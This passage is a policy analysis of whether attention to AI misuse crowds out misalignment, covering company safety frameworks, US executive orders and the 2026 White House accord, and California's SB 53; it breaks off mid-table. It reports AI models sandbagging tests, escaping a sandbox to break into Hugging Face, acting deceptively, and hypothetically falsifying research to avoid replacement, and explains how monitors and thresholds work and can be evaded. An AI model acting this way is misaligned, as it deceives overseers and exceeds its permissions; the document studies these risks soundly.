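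Tests for misuse have a similar problem. A model that deliberately answers chemistry questions wrongly, as one did in the laboratory case Musheno describes, would lower its measured uplift and might be rated below a threshold it had actually passed. So even a company that cares only about bioweapons needs some evidence that its model is not hiding what it can do. This gives misuse teams a practical reason to support work on misalignment, which favours the view that the two kinds of work are complementary.

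### What the three companies commit to

The table compares the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies adopted them voluntarily, but California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note.

| Company | Abilities with thresholds | Treatment of misalignment | Main changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
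| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Several related abilities listed for research only; compulsory monitoring of its most capable models | Persuasion dropped in April 2025; revision announced in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons; automation of AI research | A written argument in each risk report | Rewritten in February 2026 around roadmaps and risk reports |
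| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research | Exploratory levels for reasoning that could undermine human control | Deceptive alignment added in February 2025; manipulation in September 2025 |

OpenAI's framework separates tracked categories, which have thresholds and safeguards, from research categories, which do not have them yet. The research categories include sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication, all of which are central to misalignment. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability is the hardest of these criteria for misalignment to meet, for the reasons above.

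OpenAI's criteria have also excluded some misuse risks. Nuclear and radiological threats are also on the research list rather than the tracked list, and persuasion, which covers political manipulation, was removed from the tracked list in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that removal and of the company's decision to stop requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. If attention to misuse had crowded out misalignment, these misuse risks would probably have stayed on the tracked list. Instead, OpenAI left out risks of both kinds, which fits independent neglect better than crowding out. A weaker version of the complaint still holds, because thresholds suit risks with an outside actor and a measurable task. A company that requires a threshold before it tracks a risk will therefore favour misuse, even if nobody decided that misuse matters more.

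The same revision gave misalignment more space. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from shortly afterwards, welcomed the prominent treatment of misaligned models inside the company, compared with one sentence on alignment in the old version. But it called the proposed safeguards inadequate and pointed out that only the cyber category triggered them. A model that could automate AI research but was mediocre at hacking would therefore not have triggered any safeguards against misalignment.

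OpenAI has since added measures outside the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on compliance with Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. After the Hugging Face break-in, it announced that it needed an approach extending beyond that framework. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, sets up a process for disclosing cases and includes six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still writing the rules to codify the practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*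 listed safeguards for each stage of a model's life. These include alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also promised a pause in development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise to pause and introduced published roadmaps of safety goals, as well as risk reports that cover all the company's deployed models. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, adds detailed rules on outside review of those reports.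 Outsiders can now examine a long argument about misalignment, but a weak argument no longer leads automatically to a pause.

Google DeepMind comes closest to a direct threshold for misalignment. Its February 2025 framework introduced two levels of "instrumental reasoning", based on whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. At the lower level, the company would use an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, where such monitoring is no longer enough, it said the remedy still needed research. It called the approach exploratory. The September 2025 version added protocols for misalignment risks from models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The two instrumental reasoning levels measure ability, so they don't show whether a model would try to escape control. The proposed monitor also depends on readable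 reasoning, and AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

These three frameworks are among the stronger ones, but even the best frameworks score poorly. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues judged mitigations for loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because most companies describe open research questions instead of safeguards. Companies also scored near zero on finding risks that nobody has listed in advance, which suggests that misalignment is one of the risks they neglect because they work from a short list of known dangers. The scores cover what the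 2025 versions promise, so they don't measure how well companies keep those promises or how the 2026 revisions compare.

### Can proxies stand in for misalignment?

A company may be able to measure the capabilities a misaligned model would need to cause a catastrophe, instead of measuring misalignment directly. A model that can't carry out long tasks alone or contribute to AI research has few ways to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. Anthropic applied this reasoning in early 2026, when its policy required a written case on misalignment risks once a model crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold for ability in AI research.

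This works well as a warning but badly as a measure of danger, since an obedient research model and a treacherous one of equal skill would get the same score. It can also be hard to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic still did not count its research threshold as crossed in the documentation for Mythos 5.2. A day after the model's release, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing, citing expected future models and the overall rate of progress. If a threshold depends on forecasts, the company uses its own judgement to decide when it applies, much as in the biological example.

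A more serious weakness is that harmful behaviour can begin below the threshold. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered most dangerous.

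OpenAI's remedy is a broader threshold of the same type. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise alerts within 30 minutes. If staff cannot dismiss an alert about a critical security boundary as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. When it decided in August that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. In this case, a threshold for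 hacking ability, which earlier versions of the framework treated mainly as a misuse risk, directly increased protection against misalignment.

Another option is to grade the consequences. Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than US agencies use to identify a national-level event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences possible, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues derived these degrees from 12 scenarios in the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and they regard the boundaries as approximate.

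The degrees are useful for describing an incident or planning an emergency response, and could help officials apply the EU's code of practice, which names loss of control as one of four systemic risks. A company can't use them to decide whether to release a model, because they classify events rather than systems. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a deviation, the mildest degree, but it revealed more about the risk from OpenAI's models than its modest damage suggests. If a rule required safeguards only after a bounded loss of control, they would come too late to prevent it.

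Stix and colleagues recommend limits on where a system operates, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it may do without approval, because capabilities and propensities are so poorly understood. They don't propose a threshold rule, but a company could turn these limits into thresholds for deployment. For example, it could deny an agent access to a power grid until the operator has tested how failures would spread and cut the agent's permissions to the minimum. Permissions are the most practical of the proxies because an operator can check them without knowing the model's aims. But the limits have to hold against a capable model, and the one that reached Hugging Face had first escaped from a restricted test environment. Companies also have to keep the limits in place under commercial pressure, since agents are worth more to their owners when they can do more without approval.

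## US executive policy from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, a US executive order listed evasion of human control as a danger of advanced AI models, in the same definition as weapons and hacking. Over the next two years, officials wrote guidance and organised tests for weapons and hacking, but did much less about models that evade control. The Trump administration revoked the order in 2025 and narrowed the testing further, but also proposed research on understanding and controlling AI systems. A focus on misuse probably shaped the early guidance, but it does not explain the 2025 changes well.

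### Human control in the 2023 definition

President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Its main reporting duties fell on developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

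- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The wording of the last example leaves open who does the evading. "Human control" makes most sense as control over the model, since few people would use the phrase for a regulator's power over a criminal, though a criminal could conceivably use a model to deceive inspectors. Soon after the order appeared, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the text clause by clause and treated the three examples as separate national security risks (CNAS 2023). The last example describes an ability, as do the proxies that companies use for misalignment, so a model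 that could deceive its overseers would fit it even if it never did.

Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Biden did not set a lower threshold for models skilled at deception.

Developers had to give the government the results of their red-team tests (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). Until official testing guidance existed, the results had to cover four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model replicating itself. Self-replication bears directly on loss of control, and the use of tools may too. A binding federal duty therefore partly covered misalignment, although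 deception was not on the list.

The order's detailed programmes focused much more on misuse. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons. The Defense Department had to commission a study of biosecurity, and other officials had to set up screening for orders of synthetic DNA. On hacking, Biden ordered yearly risk assessments for critical infrastructure and rules to make cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. The order gave evasion of human control no programme, deadline or lead agency of its own.

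### Testing guidance that covered only misuse

Biden assigned the testing guidance to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. The assignment was broad enough to include misalignment, because the order's definition of red-teaming mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" as well as misuse. But the AI Safety Institute wrote its guidance only on misuse.

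The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July. It quotes the order's full definition in a footnote, but the main text lists only ways people might misuse a model. In that list, the example of a model evading human control became "aid deception and obfuscation", which describes a model helping a person evade others.

In January 2025 the institute published a second draft, also called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It dropped the phrase about deception from the list and said in a footnote that the guidance does not cover "accidental AI harms to public safety". It added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on hacking.

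The recommended method is also built around a human adversary. A developer lists threat profiles, each naming a worrying capability, a threat actor who might use it, and a malicious task. The guidance as written gives developers no reason to list the model itself as the threat actor, although they could, much as the Google DeepMind researchers treat a model as an untrusted insider. This is the clearest example in US policy of officials leaving out misalignment by framing a risk around a bad actor.

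The guide's focus on misuse is reasonable given its subject, and the institute might have written a companion guide on autonomous models later. Some of the guide's advice would also help against a misaligned model, such as the first draft's recommendations to protect models from theft and to measure capabilities periodically during development when forecasts are uncertain.

### Autonomy in the 2024 memorandum

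Three months after the first draft, Biden made autonomous behaviour one of the things the government would test for. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed the institute to build a lasting capacity to test models voluntarily before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two frontier models. The tests had to assess whether the models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities.

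The phrase "malicious behavior" is ambiguous because an agent can act autonomously on a criminal's orders. But a test of what a model can do without supervision is useful whether a person or the model chose the goal. The memorandum also states that harm could occur "even without malicious intent", and it directed eight departments and agencies to prioritise research on AI safety. The suggested topics included interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs.

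The same memorandum gave weapons and hacking far more support. It assigned classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency and nuclear testing to the Department of Energy, and ordered a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests. It also listed topics on which the institute should issue guidance, including measuring capabilities relevant to weapons and hacking, addressing harassment and impersonation, and preventing malicious use, but the list did not include autonomy. The 180-day deadline for the first tests fell in April 2025, after Biden had left office.

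In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate testing across the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists CBRN threats, hacking, risks to critical infrastructure and conventional military uses among the taskforce's subjects, and ends with "and more". The list doesn't mention autonomy, which the memorandum had named less than four weeks earlier, though "more" might include it.

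The taskforce's membership suggests a reason for the omission. The first members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Each was to contribute its own expertise, and none had an established focus on AI systems that evade control. The memorandum still instructed the institute, which chaired the taskforce, to test for autonomy, so the omission did not cancel that work. But it shows how a risk can be left off a list when no agency already handles it, even if nobody argues against including it.

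### The Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposal

In April 2024, four senators outlined rules for the largest AI models that left out misalignment. In a letter published by Senator Reed's office (2024), Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed that developers guard against four extreme risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Developers would notify a federal oversight body before training such a model and would need a licence before releasing it. The licensing review "would only consider" safeguards against those four risks. A developer with excellent safeguards against terrorist use could therefore get a licence even if it had no way to stop its model from copying itself to another server.

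The senators based their plan mainly on official warnings that bad actors might use AI to develop weapons or attack computer systems. They cited the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and testimony to Senate committees. They also thought Congress was already hearing about disinformation, fraud, bias and jobs, and that any comprehensive law should deal with catastrophic weapons too. They described their plan as "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks.

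The senators don't mention misalignment in their letter, even to argue that it is unimportant or that there is no time for it. Their summary of Biden's order describes a focus on CBRN and cyber risks and leaves out the example about human control. This omission is good evidence for the attention claim, since the senators had evidently studied the order and borrowed its 10²⁶ threshold. Romney did have some concern about larger dangers, though. In June 2024 he told Roll Call, in *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), that the United States had done nothing to restrict actions that could have "existential" consequences, and he wanted that to change.

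The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that has long warned about uncontrollable AI, told the senators that their framework was an excellent first step and recommended adding compulsory tests for risks from model autonomy. It gave the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023 although Microsoft never intended it to. Because such risks come from the model itself, MIRI wanted tests during development as well as before release.

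MIRI also explained why this would be difficult. Testing for misuse requires establishing what a person can get a model to do, while testing for autonomy poses the "much harder challenge" of finding everything the model can do. But MIRI expected security measures against model theft to help, at least initially, against models that try to copy themselves out. It treated a misuse proposal as something to build on, as one would expect if the two concerns are complementary.

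The senators did not take up the suggestion. In December 2024 they and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, the bill dealt only with CBRN and cyber threats. This drafting history does not directly support crowding out, because the senators had no clause on autonomy to remove. But they had been specifically asked to add one and had about seven months to do it, which makes oversight a less likely explanation for the omission in the bill than for the omission in the letter.

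### What survived in 2025

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. This removed the basis for the reporting duties on biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, as well as the one on self-replication. No presidential order replaced Biden's for more than a year, though the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some tasks in the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity resemble those in Biden's. The administration's stated objection was to regulation in general. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

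In June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says the centre will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list repeats the first three items on the October 2024 testing list in the same order but omits the fourth, system autonomy.

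"Such as" leaves room for other risks, but they must be "demonstrable," and misalignment was hard to demonstrate. No one had used AI to cause a biological catastrophe either, but a model's capabilities are easier to demonstrate than its propensities. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems only in connection with systems made by foreign adversaries, where the worry is that someone planted a backdoor (a hidden way to control or compromise the system).

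Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as the institute continuing its core mission under a new name. Both descriptions are partly right, because the centre remained the companies' main contact for voluntary testing but publicly promised to test for fewer risks.

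The Action Plan's section on testing followed the same pattern. The plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and the development of CBRN or explosive weapons. It also went further than Biden had on biosecurity. Federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on suppliers' assurances.

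Misalignment reappeared in the plan's section on research. The administration proposed a programme on interpretability, AI control systems and robustness against attack, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) with CAISI and the National Science Foundation as partners. The plan's reasoning is that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Military commanders who want predictable weapons and safety researchers who fear deceptive models would want much of the same research.

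This was a real but limited exception to the narrowing. The plan sets no budget for the programme and does not require developers to use its results. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan also objected that the administration was gutting the National Science Foundation while relying on it for much of this work.

### Displacement or a shared decline

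Up to the end of 2024, work on autonomy seems to have grown alongside work on weapons and hacking, whereas it should have shrunk if misuse had displaced misalignment. Autonomy joined the testing list in October 2024, after the Romney letter and the first draft of the misuse guidance. It disappeared from the public list only after a change of government, and Lutnick justified the new centre by attacking "censorship and regulations", not by citing a more urgent misuse threat.

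The guidance is better evidence of crowding out, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute had to decide what to write first and both drafts dealt with misuse. If its staff put off a guide to autonomy to finish the appendices on pathogens and hacking, that was crowding out in the strict sense. However, neither draft gives that as a reason, and the institute may have started with misuse because autonomy is harder to measure. It described even its approaches to misuse as nascent, and MIRI expected tests of autonomy to be harder.

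A general rejection of "safety" explains the revocation well, because Trump ended reporting duties on both misuse and misalignment. It also explains why the administration weakened some misuse policy. In the Action Plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its general framework for managing AI risks, along with references to diversity and climate change. But it doesn't explain why weapons and hacking stayed on the testing list.

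Weapons and hacking probably stayed in policy because the new administration judged AI risks by their bearing on national security. Both involved adversaries, and both had specialist agencies and working tests. Autonomous behaviour counted mainly when it involved foreign models or made AI unreliable for the armed forces. On this reading, misalignment lost its place because the administration considered it less relevant to national security than misuse, not because misuse had taken up the available attention.

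Concern about misuse may even have saved the institute. If it had worked only on misaligned AI, an administration hostile to regulation might have closed it, leaving no federal testing team to take up misalignment later. Instead the TRAINS taskforce grew, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. This had done little for work on misalignment by then. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a report from the same month, describes the government's new pre-release tests as focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

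## The June 2026 US order on models with advanced cyber capabilities

Since June 2026, the US government has had a procedure for examining powerful AI models before release. Whether it applies depends only on a model's hacking ability, so it doesn't cover a misaligned model that is poor at hacking. In September, six companies promised the White House that they would also monitor their models' alignment, but the promise is voluntary and the companies do the monitoring themselves. The June order also leaves out bioweapons and most other kinds of misuse, which makes it weaker evidence that attention to misuse crowds out misalignment.

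### How the order works

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about protecting computer systems from attack. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start improving the defences of military and civilian networks. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

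The part on AI models gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a testing procedure. They were the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and helps secure classified networks. The procedure works like this:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set a threshold.
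2. A developer who wants to take part asks the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

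Trump explicitly ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for new models. The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, reports in its summary *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* that a draft had proposed up to 90 days. Industry representatives had objected that the longer period would slow product releases.

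Outsiders can't check where the threshold lies. The think tank IAPS notes that the order doesn't specify which factors will determine it, or how much the government will publish. Secrecy does help with testing, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

### Which models the threshold catches

| | Strong hacking ability | Modest hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Model does what its developer and users intend | Covered | Not covered |
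| Misaligned model | Covered | Not covered |

The two rows are identical because alignment doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose one model helps run a company's AI research and secretly falsifies results that might lead to its own replacement, but is mediocre at hacking. The NSA would have no reason to examine it. A second model that finds software flaws better than any human expert would be covered, even if it had never exceeded its instructions. This makes sense if the aim is to protect computer networks, since a criminal could use the second model to attack a power grid, but it doesn't help anyone find the first model.

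In practice the threshold probably does better than the table suggests. Models that are very good at hacking tend to be very capable in general, and a more capable model can do more damage if it is misaligned. But the order doesn't require a covered model's developer to add safeguards, whereas OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra once it suspected that the model had reached the company's own Critical level for hacking.

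Covered models might even end up in more sensitive places, because Trump told CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A model that defends a utility's network needs extensive access to it, and Bengio and colleagues list access as one of the conditions for loss of control. An agency could decide that a badly behaved model isn't appropriate for a hospital, but the order doesn't require anyone to check how models behave.

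The procedure also depends on a planned release. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, and at that stage a developer may not yet have given the government access to a model.

The order's section on crime has a related gap. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, so prosecutors may have no one to charge if an agent breaks in without being told to.

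### Why the order covers only hacking

The order looks like a good example of misuse crowding out misalignment. TechTarget reported that a cybersecurity scare led to the order, and its rules are about hackers. The Congressional Research Service says the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector, and neither description fits an AI system with aims of its own.

But the order doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons either, although the Commerce Department had included both in the list of risks it gave its testing centre, CAISI, a year earlier. If the order reflected a general preoccupation with misuse, it would probably cover them. It seems instead to respond to one particular alarm about cyber capabilities, and leaves out all other risks, including other kinds of misuse.

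It is also unclear what work on misalignment the order displaced. The government's pre-release tests, announced in May, already concentrated on misuse, so there was no prominent federal programme of alignment tests to displace. The drafting history offers little evidence of crowding out. EDUCAUSE calls the shorter access period the most significant change between the draft and the final order, which suggests that officials did not cut a major clause on autonomous behaviour to make room for provisions on hacking. The known pressure on the text came from companies that wanted faster releases.

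### The June restrictions and the secret framework

Within ten days of signing the order, the administration went beyond a voluntary procedure. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice, despite the order's disclaimer.

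The withdrawal of Anthropic's models was not an application of the order's test, because the benchmark and the framework weren't due until August and the order gives nobody the power to block a release. So officials can evidently stop a model without first placing it above the classified threshold, and in principle they could do the same to a model that deceives its overseers. Export controls would be poorly suited to that, because they are designed to restrict foreign access to technology and a misaligned model is dangerous even if only Americans have it.

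By September the government had a framework but was keeping it confidential. In a letter dated 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). The law firm DWT (2026) warns that this kind of secrecy may give the government some discretion to widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. Officials could therefore add alignment tests, or decide against them, without anyone outside the process finding out.

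### What the September accord adds

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading for anyone used to the technical meaning of "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

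The Indian news agency ANI summarises the accord's terms in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to have four layers of control:

- internal controls on its models;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended;
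- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors.

Misalignment appears in the first layer. According to ANI's summary, companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The summary doesn't mention loss of control, deception or self-replication.

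The accord covers more than the June procedure. Its clause on unintended access would apply to a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in even if the model were still in training, a case the June procedure might never reach. How much further the accord goes depends on how companies interpret the list of areas. If they monitor alignment only where it bears on cyber, biological and chemical threats, they will still miss the model that falsifies research results. The list seems to be illustrative, but a company that wanted to do the minimum could treat it as complete.

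The auditors have a similar limitation. Their job is to assess a company's existing controls, so if the company has none against deceptive models, its auditor may have nothing to assess on that point.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, Associated Press) reports that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. It also quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who is sceptical of relying on self-policing and expects incidents like the summer's hacks to have greater consequences as models improve. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and had promised earlier the same day that the government would not limit AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press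 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but Congress had not done so by early December.

A decision by OpenAI that week shows how much still depends on the companies. The day before the signing, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Such behaviour is misalignment in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI acted on it under its own rules. Nothing in the June order would have stopped the release, though officials might have tried export controls again.

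### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Trump said at the signing that he would name about ten people to oversee the whole effort. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

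| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team; engage an outside auditor; publish a dated roadmap for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the safeguards; try to convene the independent board committee to check compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no date by which to finish their work. The deadlines refer to safety in general, so the effect of the accord's wording on alignment will depend on each company's roadmap and standards. A company could meet every deadline with standards that deal mainly with hackers. The most informative roadmaps will probably come from companies that have so far published little about misalignment, since OpenAI and Anthropic had alignment tests and monitoring before the accord.

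### Could early access serve alignment testing?

A more hopeful reading of the June order is that a procedure officials created out of fear of hackers could also protect against misalignment, as complementarity predicts. Persuading companies to hand over unreleased models is hard, but once the government has a model, its testers can look for deception as well as hacking skill. The order allows this, because it doesn't restrict what the government may test during the 30 days.

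No published document provides for it, however. The order makes access subject to requirements on "use", among other protections, so a developer could agree to cyber tests and refuse alignment tests. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary, while the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The accord includes alignment, but it gives the work to companies and their auditors and, as ANI reports its terms, doesn't connect that work to the government's early access. Biden's October 2024 memorandum listed "system autonomy" for voluntary testing before release, so a few words would be enough to provide for it, and the confidential framework may contain them.

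Alignment testers would still face practical problems. They would see only models that had already passed the hacking threshold. Because models often identify a situation as a likely test, testers would also want training records and tools for reading a model's internal activity, but the order doesn't specify how deep the government's access goes. Thirty days is also a short time to build scenarios realistic enough that a frontier model wouldn't recognize them as tests.

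If the order comes to cover misalignment, it will most likely be through the benchmark. A model that hid its ability could stay below the threshold, as it could in companies' tests for misuse, so the NSA could justify testing for such deception on cybersecurity grounds alone.

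## California and New York laws on autonomous model conduct

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that treat both a model acting on its own and a model helping someone build a weapon as possible causes of catastrophe. This is good evidence that attention to misuse did not keep misalignment out of state law. But the laws mostly require disclosure, and a developer usually has to report an incident only if it injures someone or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

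### What California counts as a catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Most of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

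- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping someone with weapons is misuse, while a model evading control is mostly misalignment, although a person could instruct it to escape. The clause on autonomous crime covers some misuse and some misalignment, since a thief could start an agent and let it choose its own victims.

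SB 53's definition covers a $5 billion cyberattack that a model carries out unsupervised, but it seems to exclude the same attack if a hacker directs the model through every step, because a human supervised it. For hacking, then, the law covers autonomous models better than criminals who use AI as a tool, which is the reverse of what crowding out would predict.

The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, so a break-in that cut the victim's market value by billions could still fall below the threshold.

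### Which incidents a developer must report

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Suppose a developer is using an agent for routine internal work, and the agent breaks into another firm's servers without being told to. The break-in causes $200 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. The table compares this event with the four kinds of reportable incident.

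| Reportable incident | Does the example qualify? |
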